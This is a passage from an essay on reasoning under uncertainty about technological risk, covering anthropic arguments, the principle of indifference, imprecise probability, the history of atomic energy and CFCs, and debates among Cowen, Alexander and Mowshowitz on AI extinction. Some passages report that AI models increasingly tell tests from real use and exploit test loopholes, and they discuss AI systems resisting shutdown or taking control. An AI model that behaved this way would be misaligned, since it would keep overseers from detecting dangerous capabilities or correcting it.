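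When Bostrom says "lucky", he claims more than a run of white balls can show. People could draw the same run because they were lucky with a dangerous urn or because the urn contained no black balls. But in his considered view, the existence of a black ball is an open question, and it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that there isn't one.

This seems right, because inventors do not draw at random. They make the easy things first and use them to make harder ones, so the early draws are not a fair sample of the urn. Laplace's rule assumes that every draw is alike. The forum post *a toy model for technological existential risk* suggests estimating the danger of the coming century from the clean record so far. Anyone who does this must make the same assumption, unless they have some other way to tell how the next draws will differ from the old ones.

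The record is also free of such disasters only for humanity as a whole. Bostrom points out that European ships and weapons could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and that the superior technology of *Homo sapiens* probably helped to wipe out the Neanderthals. These cases don't strictly fit his urn metaphor, because the groups did not invent the technology that destroyed them. But among groups that met a technology much more powerful than their own, the rate of disaster is well above zero.

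### Whether survivors can trust their own record

A more radical objection to the base-rate argument is that people will find a clean record however great the danger was, because if some invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. The physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom made this argument about natural disasters in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), writing that Earth's long survival gives "a false sense of security". Even if some cosmic accident sterilised the average region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would find that their own planet had escaped. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that estimates from past frequencies are therefore systematically too low for any disaster that would have left no observers.

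The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this is a mistake. Suppose that Jack lives on Earth, where a supervolcano could have wiped out his ancestors, and Jill lives on Mars, where there is no such threat. Both study Earth's geological record and find the same eruptions, none of them fatal. Jill can treat this as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Thomas sees no reason why Jack should draw a different conclusion just because he wouldn't have existed if an eruption had been fatal.

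Thomas explains the appeal of the opposite view by comparing it with ordinary survivorship bias. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are no evidence about the diet, since he chose them for their age. If he instead randomly picks ten young people who eat the diet, and all of them reach 100, that is strong evidence that it helps. Thomas grants that worlds with survivors tend to have had fewer dangerous eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, and in his model the two effects cancel out.

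In a discussion of the paper started by Rose's (2024) forum post, also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a commenter called Trammell identified what was right in the older argument. If something can happen but never has, its past frequency of zero must underestimate its probability. But the same is true of rain in a place where nobody has ever seen any, so the point has nothing to do with who survives. Laplace's rule already allows for this, which is why it gives 1/102 and not zero. Alexander, another participant, thought a weaker form of the older view might still hold on some odd assumptions about how observers should count themselves, but Trammell doubted even that.

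If Thomas is right, people who aren't worried about new technology can fairly cite humanity's survival as evidence, and one standard objection to them fails. But our long past is mainly evidence about dangers that existed for most of it, such as volcanoes and asteroids. Tegmark and Bostrom used a different method to calculate an upper limit on the rate of natural catastrophes, and they warned that this limit does not generally cover disasters that only a new technology makes possible, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes.

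The risk assessment of heavy-ion collisions is a good example of how someone can justify calling a new technology safe. Before physicists began smashing heavy ions together at the Brookhaven laboratory in New York, some people feared that the collisions might destroy the Earth. Nobody had run that machine before, but cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and they would set off any such disaster at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would. Tegmark and Bostrom calculated that natural disasters of this kind strike a planet like ours at most about once in a billion years, so they put the annual risk from accelerators at no more than one in a trillion. They could set such a low limit on the risk of an event nobody has ever observed because they knew a lot about cosmic rays.

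### Counting the possible futures

Cowen calls extinction by AI a distant possibility like any other. Alexander takes him to be reasoning that if there are 100 possible futures and extinction is one of them, its probability is about 1%. By the same reasoning, the aliens in the starship are unlikely to kill everyone, because they might instead want to study us, convert us to their religion, buy some uranium or settle on Venus, or they might have died long ago. Someone could get the probability that they kill everyone below half a percent by thinking of more harmless outcomes, without learning anything about the aliens.

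The same method can make the danger look much greater. Suppose we start with 99 harmless endings and one fatal one, then divide the fatal one into 50 versions, such as the aliens killing us with a disease, with heat, or by accident while landing. There are now 149 possible endings, and 50 of them are fatal. If all are equally likely, the chance of extinction is 50/149, or about 34%. This is close to Alexander's own estimate for AI, though he didn't get it this way.

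This kind of counting rests on the old idea that equally possible cases have equal probabilities. Laplace defined the probability of an event as the share of such cases in which it happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) notes that this definition is circular, because "equally possible" seems to mean "equally probable". In 1921, the economist John Maynard Keynes stated the idea more carefully and gave it its current name, the *principle of indifference*. Under this principle, you should give two alternatives the same probability if you know of no reason to favour one over the other. Keynes also warned that the principle can lead to contradictions.

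The principle works well for dice, because manufacturers take care to make the six faces alike. The philosopher John Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, shows how easily it goes wrong elsewhere. Counting only the most specific outcomes doesn't always fix the problem. If we toss two coins, "no heads", "one head" and "two heads" are not equally likely, since there are two ways to get one head. But counting those two ways separately gives the right answer only because we know how tossed coins behave. If the two coins are lying in a collector's display case, one is very likely heads up and the other tails up, because the collector wants to show both sides.

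Often there is no most specific level to count at. Norton's example is colour, which varies continuously. If someone is shining a light of unknown colour and we treat equal ranges of *wavelength* as equally likely, the violet and blue end of the spectrum, from 400 to 500 nanometres, has a probability of one third. But that end takes up nearly half of the visible range of *frequencies*, so its probability is nearly one half if we treat equal ranges of frequency as equally likely instead. These probabilities conflict, and we have no reason to prefer either measure.

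Possible futures, like colours, have no correct number, because people can divide them as finely as they like. They can divide extinction by cause, by date or by the country where it starts, and they can divide prosperity in just as many ways.

In Cowen's defence, he never said that he was counting. Every specific scenario is unlikely, and that is worth telling someone who has been carried away by one detailed story about a rogue machine. But many specific scenarios end in extinction, so extinction can be much more likely than any one of them. Similarly, guests are often late, even though any particular delay, such as a goose blocking the road, is unlikely.

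Mowshowitz asks what Cowen would count as a specific scenario. He says that someone who saw the first people use fire could have correctly predicted that humans would flourish, spread and come to dominate the Earth at the expense of other animals, even though nobody could have predicted the details.

Mowshowitz also replies to Cowen that if we really had no idea what was coming, we should expect the worst, because most possible arrangements of matter have no place for people. This is no better than counting endings for the starship, because the future is not a random arrangement of matter. His better argument is about causes. He argues that the Earth suits people so well because they have used their intelligence to make it that way, and nothing more intelligent was working against them. If more capable machines with other goals begin to reshape it, we lose our main reason for expecting it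 to go on suiting us. People can dispute this on the facts, for instance by arguing that the machines will have the goals we give them, but the unpredictability of the future is not enough reason to dismiss it.

### Whether total uncertainty means 50%

Alexander ends by proposing his own rule, which is that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, you should give it a probability of 50%. His example is "are bloxors greeblic?", which contains two words he made up. If you give any other number, you can't justify it by your uncertainty alone and need to give other reasons.

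Keynes had already shown what is wrong with such a rule, as Norton explains. Suppose you know nothing about the cover of a book you haven't seen. You have no more reason to think it is red than to think it isn't, so the probability that it is red is 50%. By the same reasoning, the probability that it is black is 50%, and so is the probability that it is blue. The cover can be only one of these colours, but the probabilities add up to 150%. The same thing happens with AI if we ask separately whether it will kill everyone, make everyone rich or change very little.

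Alexander could reply that these are not cases of *total* uncertainty, because we know that a red book isn't blue, which is more than we know about bloxors. That would save the rule only by restricting it to statements we understand as little as the one about bloxors, and nobody knows that little about AI, nuclear energy or gene editing.

Norton thinks Keynes's principle combines a sound idea with a mistake. The sound idea is that you shouldn't prefer one possibility to another without a reason. The mistake is to assume that you can always express this by giving them equal probabilities. Suppose you know nothing about how two coins came to be on a table. You have no evidence for either "exactly one head" or "heads on the left and tails on the right", so you have no more reason to expect the first than the second, even though the first also covers heads on the right and tails on the left.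 Probabilities can't represent this equal lack of support, because the probability of a broad outcome is the sum of the probabilities of its parts. So complete ignorance can't be expressed as a probability, whether 50% or 1%.

Alexander is still right that "very unlikely" is an estimate and needs reasons, but his 33% is also an estimate and needs them too. He says he reached it by thinking about the question a lot, and the arguments in his reply to Cowen don't support that number in particular.

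### "There is no evidence of harm"

People who are not worried about a new technology often point out that there is no evidence it does harm. Alexander compares this with the first weeks of the coronavirus outbreak in Wuhan. By his account, doctors looked for studies of whether the virus could spread between people and found that nobody had done one. They then told the public to relax because there was no evidence that it could, although there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

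Sometimes, though, we can learn a lot from a lack of evidence. If a man says there is an elephant in the kitchen and we look and don't see one, there probably isn't one. How much we learn depends on how likely we would be to find evidence if the harm were real. According to Bayes's theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, finding no evidence of harm makes harm less probable only if we were more likely to find none with a harmless technology than with a harmful one. The bigger the difference, the more the probability should fall.

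Suppose 200 of 1,000 new technologies are harmful, so any given one has a 20% chance of being harmful. All of them go through a safety test that never raises a false alarm but catches only 10% of the harmful ones. The test catches 20 and passes 980, of which 180 are harmful, so a technology that passes still has about an 18% chance of being harmful. If the test instead catches 90% of the harmful ones, it catches 180 and passes 820, of which 20 are harmful, and the chance falls to about 2%. In both cases, someone could truthfully announce that a technology had passed its safety test and that there was no evidence of harm.

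Thomas describes a similar case, in which a woman fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only big fish, but this is little or no evidence about whether the pond has small ones. But if she knew that someone had designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes would be evidence that there were no small fish.

Judging a safety test requires some idea of which harms to look for and how long they take to appear. A six-month trial, for example, can't detect a cancer that takes twenty years to develop. So the more unpredictable a technology is, the less a clean test result proves. The unpredictability objection therefore fits awkwardly with an appeal to the lack of evidence of harm, though people often combine them. If no one can foresee what a technology will do, no one can know that the tests checked for the right harms.

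Alexander does accept some conclusions drawn without evidence. If nobody has any evidence that a particular drug cures cancer, he assumes that it doesn't, because most things don't. He is relying on a good base rate, since researchers have tried a great many drugs. Someone who assumes in the same way that a new technology is safe again has to choose a reference class.

### Ranges of probability

If neither 1% nor 50% represents ignorance, we need another way to represent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) asks how confident a reasonable person should be that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. Perhaps 0.75 sounds about right, but it is hard to say why the answer should be 0.75 and not 0.7497 or 0.75001. Supporters of *imprecise probability* think that such questions have no answer, and that we should represent the person's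 belief by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The encyclopedia compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion and who together represent one person's state of mind.

Suppose an urn contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a red marble is one third, but the probability of drawing a blue one could be anything from zero to two thirds. The principle of indifference would make that one third as well, which hides that we know how many marbles are red but not how many are blue. Philosophers distinguish the *balance* of the evidence, meaning which conclusion it favors, from its *weight*, meaning how much of it there is, and a single probability reflects only the balance.

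Someone who is very unsure whether AI will cause human extinction might put the probability anywhere from 1% to 60%. Because their range includes both numbers, they can't say that extinction is very likely or that it is very unlikely. Anyone who has no idea how things will go can't make either claim.

This way of thinking gives Cowen a partial defence. Alexander complained that Cowen wouldn't give a number and that "distant possibility" could mean almost anything, including 33%, 1%, or the 5–10% that one survey suggested was typical of AI researchers. But the philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, argued that refusing to give a number can come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence doesn't justify one. If that is Cowen's position, his refusal is reasonable, but he shouldn't call extinction "distant"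 or "pretty unlikely", since those words describe only the low end of the range.

Some philosophers still prefer to give a probability. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* argues that it can be worth betting on our best guess even when the uncertainty is immense, and Alexander says much the same. The two approaches can be combined, since someone can give a best guess of 10% and also say that they could easily have ended up with 2% or 40%.

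With imprecise probability, a person who starts with a set of probabilities can't learn anything in some cases, a well-known problem that Vallinder discusses in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. Suppose their range for some harm covers everything strictly between 0% and 100%. After a clean result from a test that catches 90% of harms, each probability in the range falls, but some started so close to 100% that they are still near it, and the range as a whole hasn't moved. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of imprecise beliefs do not have this problem. A range of 5% to 50%, for example, falls to about 0.5% to 9% after the same clean result.

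Anyone who takes radical agnosticism literally faces this problem. If we started with no idea at all, no number of successful tests or years of safe use could reassure us. Cowen clearly thinks people learn from experience with AI, so his agnosticism can't be that radical.

### Easy disasters and long arguments

Cowen's point that disasters are easier to imagine than adaptations is a better argument than any of the three that Alexander supplied for him. Someone in 1800 who wondered what would happen if machines took over most farm work could easily have pictured hungry, unemployed labourers. It would have been very hard to picture the jobs that the labourers' descendants eventually found, such as film editing, physiotherapy and flying airliners.

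This gives people a reason to lower an estimate they reached by imagining disasters, but Cowen doesn't say by how much. If worried people put the risk at 30%, they are badly wrong if the bias has inflated it from 1%, but nearly right if it has inflated it from 20%. The bias also affects only estimates that people reach in this way. Physicists, for example, can use the behaviour of cosmic rays to work out the risk from a particle accelerator.

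Cowen's scorn for nine-part arguments also has some arithmetic behind it. If an argument for disaster has nine steps that must all be true, and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that they all are is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. Yet someone who finds each step convincing may well feel about 80% sure of the conclusion.

A 13% chance of the end of humanity is not small. The total is also very sensitive to the probability assigned to each step, rising to 39% if each step is 90% likely and to 63% if each is 95% likely.

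The multiplication is right only if each 80% is the chance that the step is true *given that all the earlier steps are*. People who dislike an argument often forget this and judge each step on its own. But when one step is true, the others tend to be more likely. If AI systems become far more capable than people and pursue goals of their own, they are also more likely to resist attempts to switch them off. If the first three steps have an 80% chance each, and the other six rise to 95% once those are true, the chance that all nine are true is 38%, not 13%.

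The number of steps, like the number of possible futures, depends partly on presentation. Anyone can split a step in two. If the original step had an 80% chance, each half should have about 89%, so that the chance of both is still 80%. A critic who gives each half 80% lowers the combined chance to 64% just by splitting the step.

Even a correct multiplication gives only the chance that things will go wrong *in that particular way*. If there were five separate nine-step routes to disaster, each with about a 13% chance, the chance that at least one would lead there would be about 51%. That figure assumes the routes are independent, which they seldom are. If all five depend on the same doubtful claim, such as that AI systems will form long-term plans of their own, they could all fail together, and the combined chance would be much lower, though never lower than the chance of the most likely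 route.

The argument from long chains can also count against optimists. An optimistic story may require that engineers notice a problem in time and find a solution, that the solution keeps working in more powerful systems, and that competing companies and governments all adopt it. Mowshowitz thinks good outcomes are the ones that need many particular things to go right. If the optimistic story has nine steps, each with an 80% chance, its probability is also 13%, although things could go well in other ways.

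Mowshowitz also denies that he or the people he agrees with argue the way Cowen describes. He can't recall anyone resting their case on the claim that destroying is easier than creating. He argues that if we build something that is more intelligent than we are, works faster and can copy itself, it will take control of the future by default, and most of what it might then do would be bad for us. He thinks most of the details could be wrong without affecting the conclusion.

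Cowen could fairly reply that a shorter argument is not necessarily more probable. "It will take control by default" combines many claims about what goals such a system would have, what people would let it do and how quickly they would react, and a critic could list them as separate steps. Mowshowitz would need to show that these claims support one another, or that if any one of them is false, there are several other ways to reach the same outcome. People have to examine the claims themselves to find out whether he can.

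## Unknown uses and known capabilities

Few new technologies could end humanity, but people also raise the unpredictability objection against warnings of crime, accidents and war. They argue that because nobody knows how people will use a new capability, we can't say that anyone will do harm with it.

Suppose a hotel gives each of its 500 guests a master key. The manager has no idea what most of them will do with it. One might let in a locked-out child, and another might look for a spare pillow. But the manager would be foolish to feel confident that nobody will steal anything. He doesn't need to know any guest's plans to see the risk, because he knows that the key opens every door and he knows a little about people.

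### One harmful use is enough

The claim that some use of a capability will be seriously harmful is true if there is even one such use, while the claim that the capability will stay harmless covers every use, including those nobody has thought of yet. Someone who says that most uses are unforeseeable therefore admits knowing very little about most of what the second claim covers.

We can sometimes know something about every use of a technology without listing them, because its capability is limited, but the limit rules out only harms that would require exceeding it. A button battery, for example, stores too little energy to heat a cup of tea enough to scald a child, however efficient the kettle. But toddlers swallow button batteries, and the current can badly burn a child's throat within hours.

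To show that harm is likely, we need probabilities as well as this logic. Suppose people will find 50 uses for a new capability, and each has a 1% chance of doing serious harm, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does serious harm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With 200 uses, the chance rises to 87%, though each use would still seem very safe to anyone who considered it alone.

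The answer depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the 50 uses are either all safe or all dangerous, perhaps because they rely on the same safeguard, the chance of serious harm is 1%. If at most one of the harms can happen, the chance is 50%. Every other pattern gives a chance between 1% and 50%.

The 1% is also made up, and at 0.1% per use the chance falls to about 5%. Like possible futures, uses are easy to split. Someone who divides "repairing phones" into repairing 20 brands of phone should also divide the risk per use by about 20, because they have not found 19 new ways for things to go wrong.

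So we can't use the sum to judge how dangerous any real technology is. But a new use adds to the chance that something will go badly wrong, unless it is completely safe or prevents harm from the other uses. Expecting a technology to have many uses that nobody has imagined is therefore a reason to be less confident that it will stay harmless.

A harmful use doesn't make a technology harmful on balance. Fire destroys houses and electric shocks kill people, but hardly anyone would give up fire or electricity. Almost every technology in wide use has done serious harm to somebody, so we shouldn't reject a new one just because it probably will too. That probability is compatible with Cowen's claim that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, but it is still a reason to try to reduce the harm. People made fire and electricity tolerable partly with chimneys, fuses and insulation, which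 they would not have bothered with if they had expected no harm.

### Underestimated and oversold technologies

It is hard to foresee how many uses a capability will have, and most of the mistakes Rosenberg collected are underestimates. People expected too little of the laser, the radio, the transistor, the computer and the telephone. The telegraph company Western Union turned down a chance to buy Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent for $100,000, and Bell had titled the patent "Improvements in Telegraphy".

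If people usually underestimate how widely a successful technology will be used, any list of its expected uses is probably too short, and someone who checks every use on the list for danger will still miss many. These cases are therefore a reason not to base confidence in a technology's safety on such a list. They are not evidence that unforeseen uses tend to be dangerous, since most of the unforeseen uses in these cases were benign, such as compact discs and eye surgery.

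Luc Soete, an economist who commented on Rosenberg's paper, suspected that historians write about such technologies because their effects were so unexpected. Plenty of other technologies disappointed, including some in the same paper. Concorde was a spectacular success as an aircraft but cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars. American governments spent heavily on synthetic fuels and an artificial heart, and Rosenberg cites both as evidence that large early commitments tend to be wasteful. Communication satellites seemed very promising until the 1980s, when optical fibre turned out to carry far more calls. Mokyr added that 70% of the new products that reach supermarket shelves are gone within a year.

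A typical proposed technology probably achieves less than its promoters hope. Most technologies that have gone further than anyone expected already worked and kept getting cheaper, whereas Concorde worked but stayed expensive.

A technology that hardly anyone uses is unlikely to do much harm, so it can be reasonable to feel calm about a new capability because you expect few people to use it. But that expectation is a forecast about its uses, and people who think such forecasts are worthless can't rely on one to justify feeling calm.

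### Predicting the outcome without the steps

People can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing the steps that will lead to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, gives an example in *Belief in Intelligence*, in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov plays a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky can't predict either player's moves. He can only guess the move that looks best to him, so he would make the same guess whoever was playing. But he expects the game to end in one of the huge number of positions that count as a win for Kasparov, and a draw or a loss would show that his prediction was wrong.

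In the other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way they will turn at any junction, but he is confident they will arrive, and he would be just as confident if they had set out from a different house.

This is an unusual way to make a prediction. Astronomers predict where a planet will be by working forward from where it is now. Yudkowsky can make his prediction without knowing where the car started, but he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city, and plans well enough to get him there.

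The prediction can fail if any of these assumptions is false. A friend who secretly hopes the passenger will stay another night may take a wrong turn on purpose, and a good driver may get lost in a strange city. Bad luck, such as a flood that closes the road, or a capable opponent can also ruin the prediction. Kasparov's skill is a reason to expect him to win only against weaker players, and in 1997 he lost a match to the IBM computer Deep Blue.

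Most technologies don't want anything, so this kind of reasoning has to be about the people who use them. Some people want other people's property, and if enough guests have a master key, one of them will probably be a thief. The hotel manager can therefore predict that a theft is likely without knowing who will commit it, which room the thief will enter, or when.

Yudkowsky's own interest is in AI, and people often use the chess example to argue that machines much more capable than humans would win any conflict with them. The example gives good reason to think that such a machine would tend to achieve its goals, but it doesn't help us work out what those goals would be. In chess, everyone knows that Kasparov is trying to win, and he can succeed only if his opponent fails. Yudkowsky himself claims to know Kasparov's motivations only "within the confines of the chess board". A machine might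 have goals that nobody knows, goals that don't conflict with ours, or no lasting goals, and much of the disagreement about AI risk is about which of these to expect.

### Atomic energy before the discovery of fission

The early history of atomic energy is a good test of whether people can judge a capability before anyone knows how to achieve it. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects four decades of scientists' hopes, fears and doubts about atomic energy.

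In the early 1900s, the chemist Frederick Soddy and the physicist Ernest Rutherford, working together in Montreal, concluded that radioactive elements give off energy because their atoms break down into atoms of other elements. In 1903, Soddy called the Earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a detonator.

Scientists could estimate how much energy radioactive atoms held without knowing how to release it. Radium gives off heat steadily, so they could measure the rate and multiply it by the average lifetime of a radium atom. Soddy (1922), in *The Interpretation of Radium and the Structure of the Atom*, put the total at about 360,000 times the energy from burning the same weight of coal. Uranium slowly turns into radium and gives off energy on the way, so he estimated that it held about 13% more than radium. He showed his audience a bottle of about 14 ounces of uranium,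 worth about £1. By his figures, it held as much energy as 160 tons of coal.

But uranium takes billions of years to release this energy, and nobody at the time could speed it up. Soddy admitted that "we have no hint of how even to begin the quest."

He also thought about what might go wrong. In the first edition of *Interpretation of Radium* (1909), he imagined a forgotten civilisation that had learned to control atomic energy. Its people might have thawed the poles and turned deserts into gardens, then lost everything through "a single mistake".

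H. G. Wells turned these ideas into a novel, *The World Set Free* (1914), and acknowledged in the dedication that he owed long passages to the eleventh chapter of Soddy's book. He also exaggerated Soddy's claim that a ton of uranium could light London for a year. In the passage reprinted in the Nuclear Museum's *H.G. Wells, "The World Set Free"*, a man can carry enough energy in his hand to light a city for a year.

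In *Chapter the First* of the novel, a scientist called Holsten discovers how to tap atomic energy in 1933, but it has little practical use for another twenty years. In 1956, England and France fight a world war against Germany and Austria with atomic bombs that keep exploding like small volcanoes, according to the Nuclear Museum.

Many scientists thought fears about atomic energy were silly. In 1922 a newspaper proposed suppressing any research that might lead to it. The physicist Francis Aston replied that the more elderly and apelike of our ancestors had no doubt complained about cooked food and the dangers of fire. A century later, Cowen compared AI with fire.

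Robert Millikan, the physicist who led Caltech, was even more confident. He was convinced that God had made nature foolproof and that "man is powerless to do any titanic physical damage." He also pointed out that only the heaviest elements would release energy by breaking up, as Aston's measurements showed, and that these make up less than 1% of all matter. But as Badash and colleagues point out, even 1% of the Earth's minable crust is a great deal of material. Millikan also ignored fusion, in which light atoms release energy by joining together.

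Rutherford had better grounds for doubt. In 1932, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in his Cambridge laboratory, split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, far more than the proton had carried. But Rutherford later said that only about one proton in 100 million had any effect. At that rate, accelerating the protons through even 20,000 volts would take more than 100,000 times as much energy as the splits released.

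In September 1933, Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from these reactions was talking "moonshine". The version Badash and colleagues quote is limited to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge", but The Times's version, which Today in Science History reprints, has no such limit. As a judgment on particle accelerators, the remark was correct. Rutherford may have been less certain than he sounded, because in about 1930 he had told a senior British defence official that research on the nucleus might one day matter to the country's defence.

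The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had read Wells's novel the year before. He had recently left Germany and was living in London when he saw a newspaper report of Rutherford's speech. According to the Nuclear Museum, he was crossing a street when he thought of a nuclear chain reaction. If an atom absorbed one neutron, split, and released two, those two could split two more atoms, which would release four, and so on. After 80 doublings, the reaction would have split about as many atoms as there are in a pound of uranium.

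Szilard didn't know which element would behave like this, or whether any would. His first candidate was beryllium, which seemed promising partly because the published mass of helium was wrong. The patent he applied for in 1934 relied on particles that nobody had detected. He thought it would cost about £2,000 to test all the elements, but he couldn't interest other physicists in the idea. He was worried enough about it to assign the patent to the British Admiralty so it would stay secret.

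Meanwhile, leading physicists were becoming more doubtful. In January 1936, Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal of using atomic energy seemed. Less than three years later, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons in Berlin and found that this produced barium, an element with a little over half uranium's atomic weight. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realised that uranium atoms were splitting in two, a process now called fission, and calculated that each split released about 200 million electron volts. Within seven years, the United States had used fission to destroy two cities.

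Badash and colleagues found no earlier speculation that heavy atoms might split, though scientists already had the data to show that this would release energy. But the chemist Ida Noddack had raised the possibility in 1934, and hardly anyone took it seriously.

People's correct predictions about atomic energy before 1939 were mostly conditional. If anyone learned to release the energy quickly, they would have an explosive far more powerful than any other, and countries at war would probably use it. Soddy and Wells could work this out from the amount of energy in atoms and what they knew about war. They did not foresee fission, and Wells was wrong about how the bombs would work. Guesses about timing were also of little use. In 1924, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane thought atomic energy would come only after people had travelled to the Moon.

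The same knowledge also led to many wrong forecasts. In 1900, an American chemist wondered whether bicycles would soon have lamps lit by radium. The press reported that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world. Rutherford once joked that some experiment might set off an explosion that turned the whole Earth into helium. A large store of energy is also not always useful or dangerous. Soddy said the energy of the tides was practically worthless.

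Soddy warned about what would happen if people could release atomic energy, while Rutherford doubted that they could. Both views were reasonable on the evidence available in 1933. But Rutherford had good evidence about only one method of releasing the energy. Anyone who concluded from his remark that atomic energy would never be dangerous was making a claim about every possible method, including those that depended on discoveries nobody had made yet.

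This is a single case, and it is famous because the fears came true, so we can't infer from it how often such reasoning succeeds. But it shows that people can sometimes foresee the consequences of a capability decades before they know how to achieve it.

### Assessing capabilities

Some experts now assess a new technology by asking what it would allow someone to do, how hard that would be and what could prevent it. They don't try to predict who will do it or when.

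In *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine applied this approach to synthetic biology, the engineering of living things and their parts. The committee compared capabilities, such as re-creating a known virus from its genetic sequence, by how easy the technology was to use, how well the product would work as a weapon, what skills and resources an attacker would need, and how far others could prevent or limit the harm. Re-creating known viruses was among its greatest concerns. It was less concerned about entirely new germs, which are much harder to design. Ranking the dangers by how frightening they sounded might well have reversed this order.

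AI companies do something similar in their frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. These frameworks often include *capability thresholds*. If a model turns out to have a particular dangerous capability, the company is supposed to add certain safeguards before going further.

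In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. To add these safeguards, the companies didn't have to predict that any novice would try, or even be sure that the models could help.

This approach works only if the tests can detect the capability. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in the tests, so a company could release a model without noticing that it was dangerous. Most of the frameworks' requirements are also voluntary.

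Unpredictability is a problem for capability assessments too, because assessors can test only for capabilities they have thought of. If a committee had assessed atomic energy in 1933 by measuring how much power accelerators produced, it would have found no danger and missed fission. Assessors can also greatly overestimate a technology's danger if they look only at its capabilities, because most people who could do serious harm never try to.

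### AI and software flaws

A flaw in a computer program can let an outsider steal data or take over a machine. Engineers and criminals can use the same tools to look for such flaws.

Bengio and colleagues name coding as one of the areas in which AI has improved most. A system that writes and corrects programs has to track what code does and detect where it goes wrong, and finding a security flaw takes mostly the same skills. A company that wanted only to build a better programming assistant should therefore have expected it to be better at finding security flaws too. The company could also have expected some people to misuse the assistant, even without knowing who they would be. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and groups linked to governments now use AI tools in cyberattacks.

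Attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws. That is partly reassuring, but if AI doubles the number of known flaws and the share stays the same, attackers will exploit twice as many.

None of this proves that AI has made software less safe overall. The flaws existed before anyone used AI to look for them, and criminals can no longer use the ones that engineers have repaired. But if AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them, attackers with similar tools may find the same flaws before they are fixed. Nobody can predict which flaw attackers will use next, but a software company can measure how long its repairs take and try to make them faster.

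## How early warnings about technologies have turned out

Soddy and Wells were right to worry about atomic energy, but people remember their warnings because of what happened at Hiroshima. To judge whether it is worth worrying about a technology before the evidence is in, we also have to look at the warnings that came to nothing, which are easier to forget.

The European Environment Agency, an EU body that informs policymakers, has published two large collections of case histories. In *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), experts on 14 hazards identified when someone first gave a credible warning about each and what people did about it. The first credible warning about asbestos came in 1898. A century later, the agency expected many thousands of Europeans to die over the next 50 years from mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos dust causes. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added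 more cases, including leaded petrol and the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan.

In nearly all of these cases, people ignored a warning and harm followed. Maynard, in *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of the 2001 volume, thought the editors wanted to encourage regulators to take precautions. He agreed that people clearly should have paid more attention in some of the cases but found others less clear. We can't use a collection chosen this way to estimate how often warnings are right, just as we can't use Rosenberg's list of surprising inventions to estimate how often people foresee what a technology is for. But we can get a good idea from the collection of how much the people who were right knew at the time.

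### CFCs and leaded petrol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that don't burn, aren't poisonous and react with almost nothing, so manufacturers once used them in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet light. Nobody had measured any loss of ozone at the time. They reasoned that because nothing near the ground breaks CFCs down, the gases must eventually drift up to the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there would split them and release chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

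According to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), scientists who warned about CFCs predicted that the world would lose 7 to 13% of its ozone over the next hundred years. The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, but scientists kept revising their estimates of the damage, and by 1984 the National Academy of Sciences thought that total ozone might increase by 1%. Then British scientists found that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about half in the southern spring of 1984. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production.

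Molina and Rowland were right about the danger but did not foresee where it would appear or how soon. The ozone hole forms because of chemical reactions on icy clouds over the pole. Nobody had included these reactions in the calculations, and they made the damage worse. Someone who followed the best available estimate in 1984 would have stopped worrying just before the hole became public knowledge.

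Joe Farman, who led the British team, wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that an end to the problem seemed to be in sight "by good fortune rather than good judgement". The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, later said that if manufacturers had happened to use bromine instead of chlorine, there might have been an ozone hole over the whole planet, in every season, by the 1970s.

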